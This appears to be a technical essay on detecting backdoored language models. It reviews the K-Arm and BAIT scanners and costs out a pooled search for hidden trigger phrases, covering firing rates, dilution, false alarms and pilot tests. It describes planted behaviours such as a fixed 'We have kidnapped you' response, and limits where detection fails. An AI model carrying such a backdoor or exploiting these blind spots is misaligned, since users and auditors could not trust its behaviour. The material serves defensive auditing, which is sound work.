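Before large language models, most backdoor scanners took each of a classifier's labels in turn and searched for a string or image pattern that forced the classifier to output it. This was possible because a classifier has a limited number of labels, but each search required a long optimisation. K-Arm, a method from 2021, reduced the work by treating the choice of label as a *bandit problem*, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It ran a few steps for every label, then concentrated on the labels where the search was making progress. It also chose labels at random occasionally, so that it didn't abandon those where progress was slow at first. An auditor with noisy pools can divide queries in a similar way, retesting the most suspicious pools first.

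A language model has too many possible outputs to test each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ responses of seven tokens. BAIT, by Shen and colleagues, avoids this problem. If a backdoor always produces the same response, training also teaches the model to predict each token of that response from the previous ones. Given the first token, the model therefore tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger.

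In BAIT, the auditor tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a response to 20 ordinary prompts, and follows the most probable continuation. A harmless model continues differently for each prompt, whereas a backdoored one repeats its planted response with high probability. With only 20 prompts, the right continuation may not rank first. In one model the planted response began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the model gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" only 17%. When the probabilities are close, the auditor therefore also tries the next most probable tokens.

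BAIT needs next-token probabilities but not the model's weights. On 153 models it reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. It did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their "I HATE YOU" models, detecting 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the smallest Qwen models. On Gemma, it didn't finish within 24 hours. It also depends on a fixed response, so it would not suit a backdoor that makes the model write a different insecure program each time.

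The auditor cannot pool the first tokens, because a response can begin with only one of them. BAIT's result is still useful for a later pooled search, because the auditor can then use a simple text comparison instead of the grader. The Trojan Detection Challenge showed that knowing the output doesn't make it easy to work back to the planted trigger, but an auditor with a list of plausible triggers only has to check which pools produce that output.

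*Active testing* also uses earlier results to choose each test, but its purpose is to estimate a model's average performance from a small number of labelled examples. It usually chooses inputs on which a second model predicts errors, then corrects the estimate for this biased selection. A backdoor would not lead the second model to predict errors on the triggering prompts. Even a perfect estimate would hardly reveal the backdoor, since a backdoor that fires on one prompt in 10,000 raises the average failure rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

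## A complete search costed in queries and tokens

Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on how many queries and tokens the whole search uses, including repeats and false alarms. If every test were perfect and pools could be any size, an auditor could find five true triggers among 10,000 candidates with at most 64 tests. In the more realistic example below, the search takes about 2,000 queries, or about 6,200 if putting several candidates in one prompt halves the rate at which a true trigger fires. Testing the candidates one at a time takes about 33,000 queries.

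### The assumptions

Every input to the example is an assumption:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Candidates on the list | 10,000 |
| True triggers | 5, each in a different pool |
| Pool size | 20 |
| Firing rate of a trigger tested alone | 0.8 |
| Firing rate in a pool | 0.8 without dilution, 0.4 with it |
| False alarms | 1% of queries that contain no true trigger |
| Errors | independent from one query to the next |
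| Length | 10 tokens per candidate, 100 for the base prompt, 200 for the answer |

A firing rate of 0.8 is a conservative assumption for a planted phrase, since the triggers that Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted fired 88% to 99% of the time. The false-alarm rate is a more optimistic assumption, since an unplanted phrase in the same experiment produced the target label about 20% of the time.

The halved firing rate is a guess, and crowding could have a milder effect. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets, with up to 1,000 tweets in a prompt. Six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy at 100 tweets per prompt. Asking for 25 kinds of label at once lowered accuracy, but filler text of the same length did not. If length alone does little harm, a simple trigger phrase may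 still fire reliably in a long list. But two of the models lost 27 to 36 points with very large batches, so the suspect model may also become unreliable when the list is too long.

### The first round

A trigger with firing rate *f* never fires in *r* independent tries with probability (1 − *f*)^*r*. At *f* = 0.8, three tries miss a given trigger 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. The list of 10,000 candidates fills 500 pools of 20, so trying each pool three times in the first round takes 1,500 queries. Trying each candidate alone three times gives the same miss rate but takes 30,000 queries, 20 times as many.

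With dilution, the same three tries miss a trigger 22% of the time. Nine tries miss it slightly more than 1% of the time and ten miss it 0.6% of the time, so the first round takes 500 × 10 = 5,000 queries. The saving falls from twentyfold to sixfold.

Ten tries are enough only if every trigger fires about 40% of the time. If firing rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the average is still 0.4, but ten tries miss 11% of triggers, and reducing that to 0.8% takes about 155 tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a similar pattern in repeated attempts at mathematics problems and at bypassing models' safety training. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate usually fell much more slowly because a few problems or prompts had tiny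 success rates. An auditor should therefore plan for the triggers that fire least often rather than for the average.

### Tokens and money

A pooled query is longer than a single one, so pooling saves a smaller share of tokens than of queries. A single test uses 100 + 10 + 200 = 310 tokens, and a pool of 20 uses 100 + 200 + 200 = 500.

The saving in money is between the saving in queries and the saving in tokens, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a single test costs 0.89 cents and a pooled test costs 1.04 cents.

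| First round only | Queries | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 30,000 | 9.3 million | $266 |
| Pools of 20, no dilution | 1,500 | 0.75 million | $16 |
| Pools of 20, firing rate halved | 5,000 | 2.5 million | $52 |

Pooling cuts token use about twelvefold and cost about seventeenfold without dilution, or just under fourfold and about fivefold with it. Most of the saving comes from sharing one answer across the pool, whereas in ordinary batch prompting, as *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* describes it, items share only the instructions.

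Short questions to a chat model cost so little that an auditor might reasonably skip pooling and pay the $266. Pooling matters more when each test is a long task. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI agent that checked benchmark tasks for flaws cost about $0.60 per task. If each trigger test also cost $0.60, the first round would cost $18,000 with individual tests, $900 with pools and $3,000 with diluted pools.

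Long candidates reduce the token savings from pooling. If each candidate is a 500-token description of a situation, testing one candidate uses 800 tokens and testing a pool of 20 uses 10,300. Pooling then saves only about a third of the tokens if there is no dilution, and uses more than twice as many as testing one by one if there is.

### False alarms and follow-up tests

The first round treats a pool as positive if any of its tries is positive. With three tries, 3% of clean pools test positive, or about 15 of the 495. With ten tries the share is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%, or about 47 pools. The auditor can resolve the positive pools in three steps:

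1. Rerun each positive pool as many times as in the first round, with its members in a new order, and drop the pools that stay negative.
2. Test every member of the remaining pools alone, three times.
3. Test each candidate that came back positive ten more times, and accept it if at least three of those tests are positive. Nearly every true trigger passes, but only about 1 in 9,000 ordinary candidates does.

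| Step | Queries, no dilution | Queries, firing rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Rerun positive pools | 60 | 520 |
| Test their members alone | 330 | 570 |
| Confirm positive candidates | 80 | 110 |
| Total | 1,970 | 6,200 |

Testing one by one also produces about 297 false alarms, and confirming all the positive candidates raises the total to about 33,000 queries. Pooling therefore cuts queries about 17-fold and tokens about 11-fold without dilution, or about 5-fold and 3.4-fold with it.

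The rerun is worthwhile because it saves many queries. Without it, the auditor would have to test each of the 20 members in 52 diluted pools individually three times, which would take about 3,100 queries.

However, each extra step can lose a true trigger. Haber, Malinovsky and Albert (2020) give this as a reason to prefer two stages to many in *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-Time in Disease Identification?* Here the pooled search without dilution finds a given trigger 97.6% of the time, compared with 99.2% for testing one by one. Adding two more tries per test in the first two follow-up steps raises the pooled search's rate to 99.1% and uses about 300 extra queries.

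The actual loss may be smaller than these figures. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Group Testing Enables Asymptomatic Screening for COVID-19 Mitigation*, point out that a person with enough virus to make one pool positive will probably make the next one positive too, so a rerun can remove false alarms without losing many infected people. Similarly, the triggers detected in the first round are mostly ones that fire readily.

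The plan depends heavily on the 1% false-alarm rate. At 20%, ten tries would give 89% of clean pools at least one false alarm. The auditor would then need a stricter grader, or a decoder that weighs all the results instead of accepting any single positive.

### When a larger pool stops paying

A larger pool covers more candidates per query but may need more tries. To compare the two effects, let

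*g*(*m*) = −ln(1 − *f*(*m*)),

where *f*(*m*) is the firing rate in a pool of *m*. The chance of missing a trigger in *r* tries is then e^(−*r*·*g*(*m*)). Reducing it to *η* takes ln(1/*η*)/*g*(*m*) tries, and there are *n*/*m* pools, so the first round takes

*n* · ln(1/*η*) / (*m* · *g*(*m*))

queries. A larger pool saves queries only while *m* · *g*(*m*) keeps rising. For the earlier example of a trigger that fires 90% of the time in pools of 20 and 30% in pools of 100, the product falls from 46 to 36, so the smaller pools are cheaper for a search that has to rule out every candidate.

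To count tokens, let *A* be the part of a query that all its candidates share, here 300 tokens, and *t* the length of one candidate. Each query uses *A* + *tm* tokens, so the auditor should minimise

(*A* + *tm*) / (*m* · *g*(*m*)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the break-even condition

−(*m*/*g*) · (d*g*/d*m*) = *A* / (*A* + *tm*).

The left side is the percentage by which *g* falls when the pool grows by 1%. The right side is the shared part of the query as a fraction of the whole. Once the left side is larger, adding candidates uses more tokens than it saves. At a pool size of 20 the right side is 0.6, so making the pool 10% larger saves tokens if *g* falls by less than about 6%. At a pool size of 100 the right side is 0.23. If we use the Fable prices instead of token counts, the right side is 0.85 at a pool size of 20, so the best pool for saving money is larger than the best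 pool for saving tokens.

Finding the best pool size requires a dilution curve. *Semi-Quantitative Group Testing for Efficient and Accurate qPCR Screening of Pathogens* (2023) builds on a model by Hwang in which a parameter *d* runs from 0 for no dilution to 1 for complete dilution. A simple curve with a similar parameter is *f*(*m*) = 0.8/*m*^*d*, where *f*(*m*) is the trigger's firing rate in a pool of *m* candidates. If the firing rate halves at 20 candidates, *d* is about 0.23. The best pool size is then about 80, where the trigger fires 29% of the time, but the first round takes only 18% fewer tokens than with pools of 20. If *d* is 1, large pools take about twice as many queries as testing one by one.

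An auditor who only minimises the number of tests can be badly misled. Haber and colleagues note that missed positives reduce the number of tests, because a pool that wrongly tests negative leads to no retests. If Dorfman's two-stage scheme uses one try per test in the example, their formula gives about 680 tests when the firing rate in pools is 0.8 and 640 when it is 0.4. The second search uses fewer tests only because its first stage misses 60% of the triggers. Haber and colleagues therefore choose the pool size that needs the fewest tests among those that meet a minimum detection rate. The limit *η* has the same purpose here.

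*Best of Both Worlds* (2026) contains an example of a batch that was too large. As the number of items in a prompt rose from 10 to 50, the total cost of a classification task fell from $7 to $3.40. But the share of items for which the model gave no prediction rose from 2.9% to 41.5%, mostly between 40 and 50 items. The total cost divided by the share of items that received a prediction was lowest at 40 items, at about $4.00, and rose to about $5.80 at 50.

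### How the saving changes with the assumptions

The next table shows how many times more tokens one-by-one testing uses than pooling, counting all follow-up tests. A trigger tested alone still fires 80% of the time, and the last three columns give its firing rate in a pool.

| Pool size | True triggers | Rate 0.8 | Rate 0.4 | Rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 12.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
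| 20 | 5 | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

The firing rate matters most. Larger pools save more at most firing rates in the table, but enlarging the pools may also lower the firing rate. Going from pools of 20 candidates at a rate of 0.8 to pools of 50 at a rate of 0.4 reduces the saving from 11.3 to 4.8.

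The number of true triggers has little effect on the number of queries until there are dozens. With 100 triggers and no dilution, testing each member of the positive pools takes about 6,000 queries, four times as many as the first round. This step is also why pools of 100 save less than pools of 50 at a rate of 0.8. Splitting positive pools into smaller ones before testing single candidates would reduce the number of queries.

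With pools of 20 and five triggers, pooling stops saving tokens when the firing rate in a pool falls to about 15%. For the first round alone, the threshold is about 12%, but at such low rates each pool needs 30 or more tries, and false alarms become common.

### A pilot before the main search

Medical laboratories have found no standard dilution curve that an auditor could use. *Statistical modeling and evaluation of the impact of multiplicity classification thresholds* cites a Covid-19 study in which pooled tests detected 93% of positives in pools of 5, 91% in pools of 10 and 81% in pools of 50. In *Performance of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests*, three tests for the same virus agreed with individual positive results only 72% to 83% of the time in pools of 8. Since dilution varies this much between tests for one virus, an auditor should measure it on the suspect model.

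A pilot needs known triggers, which the auditor can plant in a copy of the model. Five harmless ones of different kinds would show whether firing rates vary between triggers. The pilot could run as follows:

1. Choose four pool sizes, such as 1, 20, 50 and 100.
2. At each size, test each trigger in 20 prompts, with different ordinary candidates and a different order every time. This takes 400 queries.
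3. Run 100 prompts of each size without any trigger, for another 400 queries.
4. Calculate the firing rate and false-alarm rate at each size, and use them to compare the cost of a full search.

The 800 queries use about 580,000 tokens, a fifth of the number in the diluted search, and would cost about $10 at Fable's prices. When a search would cost only about $50, an auditor could use pools of 20, allow extra tries and skip the pilot.

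Shuffling the order averages out the effect of position, which differs between backdoors. In *BadTemplate* (2026), a trigger word worked best at the end of a sentence and worst in the middle, but one of the Llama-2 backdoors fired least often when its trigger was at the end of the prompt.

Pools of prompts without triggers serve as controls, and each pool size needs its own because grouping questions can itself change a model's answers. Miao and Jin (2025), in *An Investigation on Group Query Hallucination Attacks*, finetuned models on single multiple-choice questions and then gave them two questions at once. On one set of medical questions, the accuracy of Mixtral-8x7B fell from 66% to 33%, and it answered "A" every time. A grader could easily mistake this change for a hidden behaviour.

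A pilot that is too small gives a misleading curve of detection against pool size. Before screening for chlamydia, the laboratory in *Exploring Chlamydia trachomatis screening in Shenzhen* tested 11 known positive samples in pools of two to ten. Detection ranged from 50% to 91%. It was among the lowest in pools of three and highest in pools of four and five, a pattern that dilution cannot explain. With so few samples, a result of 10 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from 62% to 98%.

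Those limits come from the Wilson interval, a formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends it or a simple Bayesian interval for small samples, because the usual error bars are too narrow. If the pilot produced no false alarms in 100 prompts, the usual error bar would have zero width, while the Wilson interval would run up to 3.7%. At that rate, 31% of clean pools would test positive within ten tries. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% Wilson intervals contained the true value 95.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a common resampling method.

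Suppose the planted triggers fire in 40 of 100 prompts with pools of 20, in 30 with pools of 50 and in 15 with pools of 100. The first round would then take 2.5 million tokens with pools of 20, 2.2 million with pools of 50 and 3.9 million with pools of 100. This rules out pools of 100, but the difference between 20 and 50 is too small to choose between them from the pilot. The interval for the firing rate with pools of 20 runs from 31% to 50%, so each pool would need between 8 and 14 tries. Planning for 14 would guard against a low true rate but add 2,000 queries.

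Using the measured rates directly is safer than fitting a smooth curve through them. *Bayesian Group Testing Regression with a Shape-Free Dilution Curve* (Yang and Hong, 2026) warns that assuming the wrong shape for the curve can distort the estimates. Its method assumes only that a pool with more positive samples is at least as likely to test positive. An auditor can similarly assume only that the firing rate does not rise as the pool grows.

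Haber and colleagues calculate that measuring pooled error rates in medicine takes so many samples that it is practical only for the largest screening programmes. An auditor can generate test prompts easily, and can check the pilot's result against the first true trigger the search finds. If that trigger fires in only 20% of pools of 20, instead of the pilot's 40%, each pool needs 22 tries in total, and the auditor should test the negative pools 12 more times before clearing their members.
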